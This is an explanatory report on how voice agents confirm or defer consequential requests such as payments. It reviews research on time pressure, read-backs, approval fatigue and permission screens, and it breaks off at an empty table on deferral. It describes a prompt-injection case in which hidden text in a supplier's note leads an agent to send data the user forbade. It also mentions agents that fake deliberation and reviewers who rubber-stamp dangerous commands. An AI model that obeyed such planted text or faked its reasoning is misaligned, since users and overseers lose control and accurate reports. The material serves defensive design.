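In its guide to evaluating voice agents, OpenAI recommends following each request through to its result. In its example, a caller wants a table for Maya "on August 7—sorry, August 6". The agent passes if the restaurant's system ends up with exactly one reservation, for 6 August, and the agent confirms it only after the booking tool has succeeded. Other cases test whether the agent books a table when the caller only asks if one is free, and whether an echo on the line leads to a duplicate booking.

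Even a success message from the tool may not be enough, because it can mean only that the bank accepted an instruction, not that the money went to the right person. For a consequential request, the agent can check the account again and compare the payee, the amount and the number of payments with what the customer last said. Xu and colleagues insist on this kind of check because a model's own statement that it succeeded is not independent evidence.

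Live services make this harder. Xu and colleagues cite Yuma Voice AI, a company whose documentation describes agents that look up a caller's order, obtain spoken confirmation, and then change an address, cancel the order or issue a refund. This vendor description does not establish how often the agents act wrongly or correct their mistakes. Real systems also time out, save only part of a change, or receive a conflicting change from someone else. If a bank does not respond to a payment request, the payment may or may not have gone through. The agent should check whether it did before trying again, and meanwhile tell the customer that the outcome is not yet confirmed.

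## Does more time to think lead to better decisions?

People usually make worse judgements when hurried, but making them wait longer than they would choose to has seldom helped. Experiments suggest that extra time helps mainly when people have something to do during it, such as checking a document or answering a question. Nearly all of this research used screens and text, so it applies to voice agents only indirectly.

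### Trading speed for accuracy

Psychologists often model a quick decision between two answers as a running count of evidence. A person takes in one small piece of evidence after another, each favouring one of the answers, and decides when one answer is far enough ahead. People require a smaller lead when they are in a hurry than when they are being careful.

Suppose a customer is judging whether a payment request is genuine. Each piece of evidence takes a tenth of a second to absorb and points to the right answer 60% of the time. If the customer decides when one answer leads by *k* pieces, the chance of being right is 0.6^k ÷ (0.6^k + 0.4^k). These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

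| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of being right | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 69% | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 77% | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 | 88% | 1.9 seconds |
| 8 | 96% | 3.7 seconds |

Extra time helps most at the start. Going from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds adds 17 percentage points, while going from 1.9 to 3.7 seconds adds only 8.

The model assumes that evidence keeps arriving, but a customer sitting in silence on a phone call has only their memory to work with. It also assumes that most of the evidence points the right way. If a scammer supplies the evidence, and each piece points to the right answer only 40% of the time, then holding out for a lead of five instead of one takes longer and lowers the customer's chance of being right from 40% to 12%. This may partly explain why some victims of the Social Security scam kept obeying the caller for hours.

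A simple count describes brief judgements well, such as whether two account numbers sounded the same. It is less accurate for deciding whether a two-year contract is good value, because that involves remembering, comparing and asking questions.

### Spotting fraud against the clock

*The impact of time pressure and type of fraud* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) tested whether a time limit makes people worse at recognising fraud. The researchers recruited 170 people in China through the messaging service WeChat and showed them 16 short scenarios, half genuine and half fraudulent. Half of each kind promised a gain and half warned of a loss. Participants rated how legitimate each scenario was. Half of the participants had a time limit for each scenario, and the other half had no limit.

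The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell frauds from genuine scenarios. It combines the hit rate, the share of frauds that the person recognised, with the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine scenarios that they wrongly called fraudulent. A standard formula turns each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve, and d′ is the hit rate's z-score minus the false-alarm rate's. A person who calls everything a fraud has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so they score zero. A person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% scores about 2.

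The average score was 1.70 with a time limit and 2.49 without. These figures appear to be totals of two scores, one for gains and one for losses, because the article's averages for gains and losses add up to the midpoint between 1.70 and 2.49. If so, the difference is smaller than it looks, and someone equally good at recognising frauds and genuine messages would be right about 66% of the time with the limit and 73% without it. The article also describes the rating scale in opposite directions, so readers cannot fully check how the researchers turned answers into scores.

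The time limit made a significant difference only in scenarios involving a possible loss. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of easy money looks suspicious at first sight, while a message about an account problem takes more reading to judge. Many phone scams claim that there is a problem with an account.

The time limits were not very strict. The researchers set each one by rounding up the average time the unhurried group spent on that scenario, so 36.4 seconds became 40 for the first. Many people in the hurried group must have had about as much time as they would have used anyway. But the instructions warned them that the page would move on by itself and that missing answers could affect their payment. The hurried group reported feeling more pressure, which may have caused some of the harm.

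Forty seconds is about 200 times as long as a typical turn gap, and the participants read the scenarios without talking to anyone. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a customer who answers after a fifth of a second makes a worse decision than one who answers after two seconds. It is more relevant when a caller says that an account will close unless the customer acts before hanging up. The customer then has minutes to decide and, as in the scenarios where the time limit did harm, faces a loss. An honest agent reporting a real problem could so avoid setting any deadline that the problem does not require.

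### When waiting longer adds nothing

A larger experiment compared time limits with forced waits. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, gave 3,667 British residents five questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 pence, but the answer is 5. Each condition had about 200 people.

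| Condition | Median time per question | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 1.5 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | 9 seconds | 1.6 |
| No instructions about thinking | 17–19 seconds | 2.2 |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 2.2 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds | 28 seconds | 2.3 |
| Earn 20 pence per correct answer | 21 seconds | 2.5 |
| Explain each answer in writing | 78 seconds | 2.5 |
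| Short training on common errors beforehand | 23 seconds | 2.7 |
| Longer training beforehand | 25 seconds | 3.2 |

Time limits lowered scores, but forced waits did not raise them, even with an on-screen instruction to consider the answer carefully. The 10-second wait could hardly have helped, since most people took longer than that anyway. The 20-second wait slowed people down, but they scored no better than those who chose their own pace. People who had done the longer training answered a little faster than those who had to wait 20 seconds and got almost one more question right.

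Extra time did help people who had just rushed. In another condition, participants first had five seconds to answer each question, then at least ten more to reconsider. Their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.1, about the same as that of people who never had a time limit. A pause after a hurried "yes" may therefore make the decision as good as an unhurried one, but no better.

People often keep their first answer when given a chance to reconsider. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked 419 people to give an immediate answer and then take as long as they liked over a final one. One type of problem described an event attended by 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and asked which group a "strong" person picked at random probably belonged to. The group sizes make a technician more likely, but "strong" suggests a boxer. Other problems asked whether a believable conclusion really followed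 from two statements. To keep the first answers quick, the researchers set a three-second limit, made people memorise a pattern of dots, or did both. In one experiment they only instructed people to answer quickly.

On the technician-and-boxer type of problem, people were right both times in 30% of cases and wrong both times in 57%. They corrected a wrong answer in only 10% of cases and abandoned a right one in 3%. Results were similar on the logic problems, where people corrected a wrong answer in just 6% of cases. Of the final answers that were right, three-quarters on the technician-and-boxer type and 88% on the logic problems had been right from the start. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports the same pattern for simpler tasks, including the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells.

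This weakens the idea that a quick answer is a thoughtless one. A customer who approves a payment at once may be right. It also weakens the case for pauses, because a customer whose first impression is wrong will probably still have it ten seconds later.

A specific hint seems to help more than extra time alone. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 correct answers on eight trick questions. After the researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, they averaged 3.9. A voice agent usually cannot tell a customer that a decision is wrong, but it may be able to point out a detail worth checking. Instead of "take your time", it could say "This account number is different from the one you paid last time", which gives the customer something specific to reconsider.

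These are puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and everyday requests may be different. A customer who hears an unfamiliar account number has no intuition about whether it is correct, so thinking harder will not help, but ten seconds to find the invoice might.

### How solid is the evidence on haste?

Psychologists have had trouble replicating parts of this research. Isler and Yilmaz left out several well-known ways of encouraging reflection, such as showing people a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker*, because those methods had failed in replications. They also warn that small samples may have produced many of the effects reported in earlier studies. Their own finding on time limits is more reliable because they tested about 200 people in each group and registered their hypotheses in advance.

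One weakness of time limits is that people miss them. In the five-second condition, participants answered in time on only 30% of questions. If researchers discard the late answers, the remaining ones overrepresent fast people and easy questions. If they keep them, the hurried group includes answers that took longer than the limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?*, which tested whether haste makes people more generous in a game about contributing to a common pot, told participants that they would forfeit any extra earnings if they answered outside the time limit. Its results supported the claim that intuition makes people more cooperative, but the game measured generosity rather than accuracy.

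The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises research in which time pressure reduced analytical answers only slightly. Haste also does not always make people more likely to say yes. Buyers in Sugden and colleagues' card game accepted fewer offers when they had less time. A hurried customer may turn down more good proposals as well as approve more bad ones.

### Does a slower machine help?

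A company could slow down its agent instead of asking the customer to wait. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such a delay in text chat. They had 240 American adults work with a chatbot on tasks such as writing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend. Each person's chatbot had a fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each reply. GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

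Waiting longer for a reply had no detectable effect on how people worked. They sent about as many requests, and copied and pasted about as often, whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. But they rated the slower replies as more thoughtful, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale after 9 or 20 seconds, compared with 5.8 after 2 seconds. Ratings of usefulness rose from 6.2 at 2 seconds to 6.4 at 9, with no significant gain at 20.

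Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five, all of whom had the nine-second delay, described using the time themselves, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next request. People may see a delay as meaningful because they value deliberation in general. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that people judge deliberation to be better than intuition for complex reasoning.

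A pause could therefore make an agent more convincing without making the customer more careful. But the ratings rose only slightly, and when Tan and colleagues asked people directly whether they trusted the information, the delay made no significant difference. The chatbot's replies contained no planted errors, so the experiment could not show whether waiting helps people catch them.

According to *Hear You in Silence* (2026), a 2019 experiment by Park and colleagues did find that people trusted an algorithm more, and followed its advice more often, when it gave accurate advice slowly. That extra trust helps the customer if the advice is right, but it would work against them if an agent had misheard the payee or was promoting a poor contract.

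### Making people think before they see the answer

Some designers withhold the AI's answer until people have formed their own view. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which includes requiring people to reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the systems were often less pleasant to use.

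Such designs involve both a delay and mental work, so it is hard to know which one helps. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate them. They asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI, and some had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Two other groups began with a chatbot that guided them but did not write the text. In the "engage" group, writers got the full chatbot once they had stated a position and given an argument for it. In the "timed" group, each writer got it after the same number of minutes as someone in the engage group, regardless of what they had done by then.

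Waiting did not ensure that people did the work. Of the 60 people in the timed group who received the full chatbot before they finished, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half of the passages contained an error. Average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences, which was disappointing for both approaches. The engage group was quicker, taking 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.3 in the timed group and 22.2 in the ordinary chatbot group. But they had spent almost five minutes longer on their essays than the ordinary chatbot group, so they saved no time overall.

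The comparison between work and waiting is also imperfect. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group later than the others, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the full chatbot when they should have.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared a wider range of frictions, which are deliberate slowdowns meant to make people think again. The 24 participants wrote eight short texts, six of them with a chatbot that added some form of friction. One chatbot hid its reply after 15 seconds, one showed it only while the user held down four keys, and one answered only with questions that challenged the user's ideas.

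All six made the work slower and more demanding than an ordinary chatbot did. On average, people also took longer than when they wrote without AI. The chatbot that only asked questions most improved people's later recall of their own text, from 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot to about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vanishing reply mostly annoyed people, and one participant thought its only use would be "to frustrate" the user.

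Some participants found ways around the obstacles. When a chatbot required at least 20 words per request, one person padded theirs with repeated letters. A customer on the phone can do something similar by saying "yes, yes, fine" to every question. The study suggests that a slowdown can fail if people see no point in it, but it was small and measured memory and effort, not whether people made better decisions.

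### Friction in a conversation

An agent can also add friction through what it says. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways speakers slow a conversation down into five types. The examples below apply them to the €2,400 payment to a builder.

| Type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption reveal | States something they had taken for granted | "I assume you mean the builder you paid in June." |
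| Reflective pause | Stops or hesitates before going on | "Let me check that." |
| Reinforcement | Repeats something they said earlier | "As I said, the account is new." |
| Overspecification | Adds detail that nobody asked for | "The number came from an email this morning." |
| Probing | Asks a question | "Which invoice is this for?" |

The researchers tested three of these types of friction in typed conversations between an AI agent and an AI playing the user. Without deliberate friction, the agent met the user's requirements 56.4% of the time when booking hotels, restaurants and the like. Extra detail raised this to 61.9%, questions to 59.9% and stated assumptions to 59.0%. Using all three gave the best result, 62.8%.

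Adding more friction did not always improve results. In simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it in the right place, an agent that never spoke succeeded 51.5% of the time. Asking questions raised this to 59.0%, but combining all three types of friction lowered it to 46.1%. İnan and colleagues suspect that the agent used too many of its limited steps talking. Callers also have limited patience, though tests with a simulated user don't measure how much.

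These results support asking questions when a user gives an instruction, because success meant that the agent did what the user wanted. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that proposes something the customer should refuse. The simulations also left out the reflective pause, so they provide no evidence that silence helps.

### Designing a pause for speech

None of these experiments tested whether a pause helps people catch a mistake in a spoken request. According to *Hear You in Silence*, which examines pacing in conversational agents, most earlier work treated a delay as a technical flaw to reduce or hide. For now, designers can at best combine the results from text with what researchers know about conversation.

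The effect of **a silent pause** depends on where the agent puts it. If the agent asks "Shall I send it?" and then goes quiet, the customer is expected to speak, and their silence may sound like reluctance. If the agent gives the payee and the amount, then waits a few seconds before asking, the customer can think without being expected to answer. But silence on a phone line is ambiguous. Even with a pulsing cursor on the screen, one of Tan and colleagues' participants wondered during a 20-second delay whether their internet connection had failed. A caller has no cursor and may start asking "Hello?" much sooner.

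**A filled pause**, such as "one moment", shows the customer that the line is still working and that it's still the agent's turn to speak. But if the agent keeps talking, it can distract a customer who is trying to compare two numbers. A filled pause can also be dishonest. Tan and colleagues cite a classification of manipulative designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which a system pretends to be thinking so that people overestimate its reasoning. An agent that says "let me look into that" when it isn't looking into anything would be doing this.

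**Announcing the purpose of a pause** avoids the pretence and gives the customer a reason to use the time. "I'll wait while you find the invoice" is better than silence because the invoice is new evidence that does not depend on the agent. The announcement would also cost the operator almost nothing.

**A question** that can't be answered with just "yes" requires more thought from the customer than a pause does. To answer "How did you get the new account number?", the customer has to recall where it came from, and the answer may alarm them or the bank. Agents would need to save such questions for consequential requests, since customers who hear them with every small payment will learn to answer without thinking. A scammer may also have told the customer what to say, as with the gift-card buyer who said that the cards were for the children.

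The designer must also decide **who can end the pause**. A customer who cannot skip it may get as frustrated as the people whose chatbot kept hiding its reply, but if skipping is allowed, a scammer coaching the customer could tell them to do it. One compromise would let customers lengthen any pause but not shorten the one before a first payment to a new account. A full-duplex agent could hear "hang on" at any point and stop the countdown.

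What happens when a pause ends matters as much as how long it lasts. An agent that says "I'll send this payment in ten seconds unless you stop me" treats silence as approval, so a customer who is confused, or has put the phone down to look for the invoice, will pay. It would be safer to send nothing until the customer answers. Waits of hours or days raise different questions, because the customer can hang up in the meantime.

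A bank could compare these designs by giving volunteers the same spoken payment requests, some with a wrong detail, and changing only the pause. It would need to count the correct requests that volunteers refused as well as the incorrect ones they caught. Otherwise, a pause that only made volunteers suspicious of every request would look like a success. The d′ score that Lyu and colleagues used to study fraud would distinguish better error detection from general suspicion.

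## When is a spoken yes a reliable confirmation?

A spoken yes is most reliable when the customer has just heard the details that matter and knows whether they are right. It is less reliable when the question leaves those details out, or when the customer has already said yes to many similar questions. It gives very little protection when somebody has deceived the customer into wanting the action.

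### Four kinds of confirmation

In a confirmation, a person approves a stated action before the system carries it out. Suppose a patient phones a clinic and asks about Thursday. The table shows four ways the clinic's voice agent could confirm what it understood, and which problems each could catch in principle. The table does not give measured rates.

| Type | Example | A misheard word | A wrong intention | A changed mind |
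|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | "Booking Thursday. What time?" | If the patient ignores the question and corrects the day | If the patient notices the word "booking" | Unlikely, because the agent has moved on |
| Explicit yes/no question | "Shall I book it?" | Only if the question repeats the word | Yes, because it names the action | Yes, because "no" is a complete answer |
| Read-back by the agent | "Thursday the tenth at three, with Dr Weber" | Yes, if the patient listens to every detail | Only if the agent also names the action | Only if the agent waits for an answer |
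| Restatement by the user | "What would you like me to book?" | Yes, if the software compares the answer with its record | Yes | Yes |

A wrong intention means that the agent recognised the words but not their purpose. The patient may only have wanted to know whether Dr Weber works on Thursdays.

Implicit confirmation is the quickest kind. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers, gives the example "Next, I need the size of your peppermint latte". The customer hears what the system recognized and has to speak up only to correct a mistake, but the system also treats a distracted customer's failure to object to the latte as agreement.

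Restatement demands the most from the user. Clinicians use a version called teach-back, asking patients to explain instructions in their own words, because a patient can say "yes, I understand" without understanding. A banking agent could ask, "Who is this payment for, and how much is it?" If the answer differs from the agent's record, one of them is wrong. Restatement adds a turn to the conversation, and the agent may mishear the answer too.

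None of the four reliably catches a person who has been deceived. A customer who believes she is moving her savings to a safe account will say yes and mean it, and she can restate the amount and account number perfectly because the scammer has just dictated them. A read-back might help if it included a fact that contradicted the scammer's story, such as that the "safe account" belongs to a private individual. The agent itself can also persuade the customer. Xu and colleagues warn that a persuasive voice worsens consent problems when the system is asking for permission.

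### How people answer when the machine is wrong

Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 phone calls in which 20 people asked two Dutch systems for train times. When one caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, the system asked what day they wanted to travel to Winsum, and later offered Utrecht and Zutphen. Of the 443 confirmation questions the researchers analysed, 145 contained an error.

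| When the question contained an error | Explicit question | Implicit question |
|---|---|---|
| The answer included "no" or an equivalent | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| The answer corrected a detail | 72.6% | 92.3% |
| The caller said nothing | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Average length of the answer | 3.4 words | 7.1 words |

People rarely said "no" to an implicit question that contained an error, because a question like "On what day do you want to travel to Winsum?" is not a yes/no question. To correct the error, they had to reject an assumption in the question, which took about twice as many words. Only 29 of the implicit questions contained errors, so these percentages are rough.

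Even after an explicit question, a system that checked only for "no" would have missed more than two-fifths of the objections. The best single warning sign was the absence of a yes. It identified 94% of the explicit questions that contained an error, and 88% of the answers without a yes followed an error. The answers to the other 6% or so included a yes, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". A voice agent could therefore act only on a clear, unqualified yes and ask again after any other answer. Today's language models handle "yes, but" much better than those systems did, though they still have to wait for the rest of the sentence before acting.

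Krahmer and colleagues set aside 44 other exchanges, including those in which callers accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. Their percentages therefore mostly describe what people do once they have spotted a problem, and do not show how often people notice errors.

Corrections can also go wrong. Krahmer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Levow in which a system misrecognised 16% of utterances that followed a correct recognition and 44% of those that followed an error, probably because people over-pronounce words when they repeat themselves. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but corrections can still fail. In one case in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system wrote "Zoe", though in another case a series of targeted questions cut the word error rate of a garbled financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%. After any correction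 to a consequential request, the agent should read the new detail back as well.

### Read-backs in aviation and medicine

Air traffic controllers have relied on spoken checks for decades. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. When a voice agent reads back a request, the customer has the controller's job. They know what they asked for and have to notice if the agent repeats it differently.

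Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 48 hours of recordings from ten American control towers. Among 8,444 instructions and other substantive messages, pilots made only 19 read-back errors. Controllers missed seven (37%), but with so few errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 62%. Cardosi also cites a study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold of the radar rooms that guide aircraft near airports, where controllers corrected only half of the errors. Later research that counted errors differently has put the share of misses far higher.

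These were trained professionals who knew that a missed error could cost lives, though they were also handling other aircraft. A customer at home may have nothing else to do, but has no training and may not expect an error. Nobody has established which group listens better.

The most common error, four of the 19, was confusing the left and right runways of the same number. Such a read-back is almost entirely correct, like an account number with one wrong digit. Longer instructions were also more prone to errors. In Cardosi's earlier study of aircraft in mid-flight, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of messages but 26% of read-back errors. A first payment to a new payee easily contains that many pieces. But Nuance advises against confirming every item separately, because unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a conversation. An agent could address both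 concerns by reading back two or three related details at a time.

Sometimes pilots reply only "roger", which leaves the controller nothing to check. An agent that says "Got it" does the same to its customer.

Hospital teams use a similar routine called closed-loop communication, in which the person receiving an order repeats it and the person who gave it confirms. They often skip it under pressure. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams completed the routine for 111 of 151 drug orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9%). An earlier accident prompted the study. A young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order.

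Repeating an incomplete order exactly would not have supplied the missing information, because a read-back only exposes differences between what one person said and what the other heard. Software often fills such gaps without telling the user. The Dutch train systems, for instance, defaulted to same-day travel. A voice agent's read-back should therefore include any details the agent filled in itself, such as which account the money will come from.

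In a survey of 92 surgical staff, reported in *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, all groups agreed strongly that read-backs reduce errors. Nurses agreed most strongly that lack of time was a barrier. The survey did not measure whether read-backs reduced errors.

### The fiftieth prompt

People who repeatedly approve the same kind of request tend to stop examining it. The best recent evidence comes from programmers who use a screen to approve commands before an AI coding agent runs them.

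Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

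The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the prompts work badly, since it published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace most of them. Even so, a catch rate of 17% near the start of a session is low, and habituation cannot fully explain it.

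Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work. This may be because plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to understand, but people may also reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes the same fatigue among software practitioners, who said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Some users switch the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds automatic approval in 80. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

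People who approve actions automatically may still keep some control by interrupting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting is easy in speech, but it helps only if the application stops the action itself when the user says "wait".

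Asking people fewer questions does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

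People in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the assistant then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the same actions among people who decided on every action individually. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test that. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Approving an action nobody requested is not always a mistake, and some approvals may have been sincere. All 31 people in the group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it.

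### What habituation does to 1,000 requests

Suppose a bank's voice agent takes 1,000 requests, mishears 30 of them, and reads every request back. If customers catch 60% of the errors, close to the 63% that controllers caught in Cardosi's study, they correct 18 and the other 12 go through.

| Share of errors customers catch | Errors corrected | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 12 |
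| 40% | 12 | 18 |
| 18% | about 5 | about 25 |
| 5% | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 |

The third row assumes that the catch rate falls in the same proportion as among Anthropic's testers, where it fell from 17% to 5%. Few callers would hear 50 read-backs in one call, but someone who used the agent every day would hear that many within two months. It is unknown whether habituation builds up over weeks as it does within an hour.

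The bank could instead have the agent read back only consequential requests. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are consequential, and the agent mishears three of those. If it reads back every request, and customers have grown so used to this that they catch only 18% of errors, two or three of the consequential errors will go through. If it reads back only the 100, and customers still catch 60% of errors, about one will. But all 27 errors in minor requests will then go through, instead of about 22.

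*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a mathematical model of reviewers who tire. In the model, software that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than software that sends five. The paper uses real scored data but no human participants, so it shows what follows if people tire but doesn't measure how fast they tire. The selective approach also depends on the software recognising which requests are consequential, because a consequential request that it misclassifies gets no read-back.

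### Asking about the consequence

How often people catch a problem also depends on what the question includes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but a yes would send the full invoice data, which the user had prohibited.

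The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
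| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and people took about half a minute on each decision.

An agent can state the consequence of an action in one sentence, whereas nobody could follow a 12-step log by ear. The agent could say, "This file contains the individual invoices, and you told me to send only totals. Should I send it?" For a payment, it could say, "You have never paid this account before, and I can't reverse the transfer." No one has yet tested whether such sentences work as well in speech as they did on a screen.

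Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the details from a record of what the system will do, not from the agent's description, and checking again if anything changes after the person approves. In the earlier example, this would prevent the agent from saying "Dan" when the payment order is for "Dana".

In longer tasks, it also helps to confirm intermediate steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which doing so cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. A travel agent that checks the city before it searches for flights and hotels has less to redo if the city is wrong. The speed and preference figures don't measure how many mistakes people catch, though.

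### Approving on a second channel

A second channel is a route other than the current call, such as a banking app. The European Union's payment rules require a strong form of second-channel confirmation for many electronic payments. The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and payee. Banks may skip this step in some cases, including small payments and payments to people the customer has listed as trusted.

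The customer could ask a voice agent for the €2,400 transfer to the builder, then see the name and amount in the app and approve them with a fingerprint. The customer can reread these details and compare them with the invoice. Approval in the app catches an agent that misheard the payee or misreported what it was about to do. It also stops a stranger with a cloned voice, unless the stranger also has the customer's phone.

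It does not stop habituation, because people can tap a button without reading. It also does not protect someone who still has a scammer on the line, as Ruth's case showed.

Purchase codes on smart speakers help restrict who can place an order. Amazon's Alexa, for example, lets owners require a spoken four-digit code, which can stop a child from buying toys unless the child has overheard it. The code is the same for every order, so it does not show that the customer heard the right item or price. It is also spoken over the same channel as the order. The account digits that American telemarketers must sometimes collect have the same limitations.

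A second channel is harder for some people to use. A blind customer may rely on a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud and would compete with the agent if both spoke on the same phone. The agent could stay quiet until the customer has finished in the app. A driver should not be reading a payment screen, so the agent would have to hold the payment until the car is parked. If a customer has only a landline and so can't use the app, the bank could call back on the number it has on file, or accept digits entered on the phone's keypad, which is at least a more deliberate act than saying yes.

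Many customers also use the same phone for the app and the call, so a thief who has the phone unlocked may control both. Requiring the app for every request would exclude some customers and annoy others. A bank could instead require a second channel only for large payments and new payees, and let customers choose in advance one they can use.

### What developers tell builders to confirm

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends requiring human approval selectively, because sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Agents can read information on their own, and low-risk changes need one person's approval. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can include a separate channel. Fixed rules should decide which category an action falls into, because malicious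 text that misleads the agent could also cause a language model to classify the action as harmless.

Amazon's tools offer two ways to ask for confirmation. With "user confirmation", the agent pauses and sends the function's name and values to the application, which asks the user a yes/no question. With "return of control", the application receives the whole proposed action and can change, check or reject it. The first option could easily produce a poor spoken question if a developer simply had the agent read out the function name. AWS also says that reviewers need to know the potential consequences, and that the system should normally block an action if nobody answers in time, which on a phone call would mean treating silence as a no.

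AWS's advice covers AI agents in general, but *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026) deals specifically with speech. Hall wrote it for LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice agents. Hall's central rule is that the agent proposes an action and a person, often a member of staff, must commit to it before it takes effect. An agent might handle a $50 billing question alone but pass a $5,000 refund to a person. Before transferring a call, it should summarise the request and confirm what the caller wants. Hall adds that approving requests without reading them is worse than having no approval step, because it creates a false sense of security.

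AWS advises builders to check approval records for signs of fatigue. The records can be hard to interpret, since a 99% approval rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that nobody is listening. A bank could find out by having volunteers make payments in a test system that sometimes reads back a wrong digit, then comparing how many errors they catch in the first week and the eighth.

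## When should an agent put a decision off?

An agent should put a decision off when the wait is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Deferral means leaving a decision or action until after the conversation, or passing it to another person. Unlike a pause of a few seconds, deferral gives people hours or days to check a request away from whoever is pressing them to accept it. Banks, brokers and police forces already delay payments to prevent fraud. Their schemes weren't designed for voice agents, but they show how deferral works and fails with real payments.

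### Six ways to wait

Suppose a customer asks a bank's voice agent to send €2,400 to a builder whose account number has just changed. The agent could defer the payment in any of these ways.

| Form | What the agent does | Who can override it | How a deceiver might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
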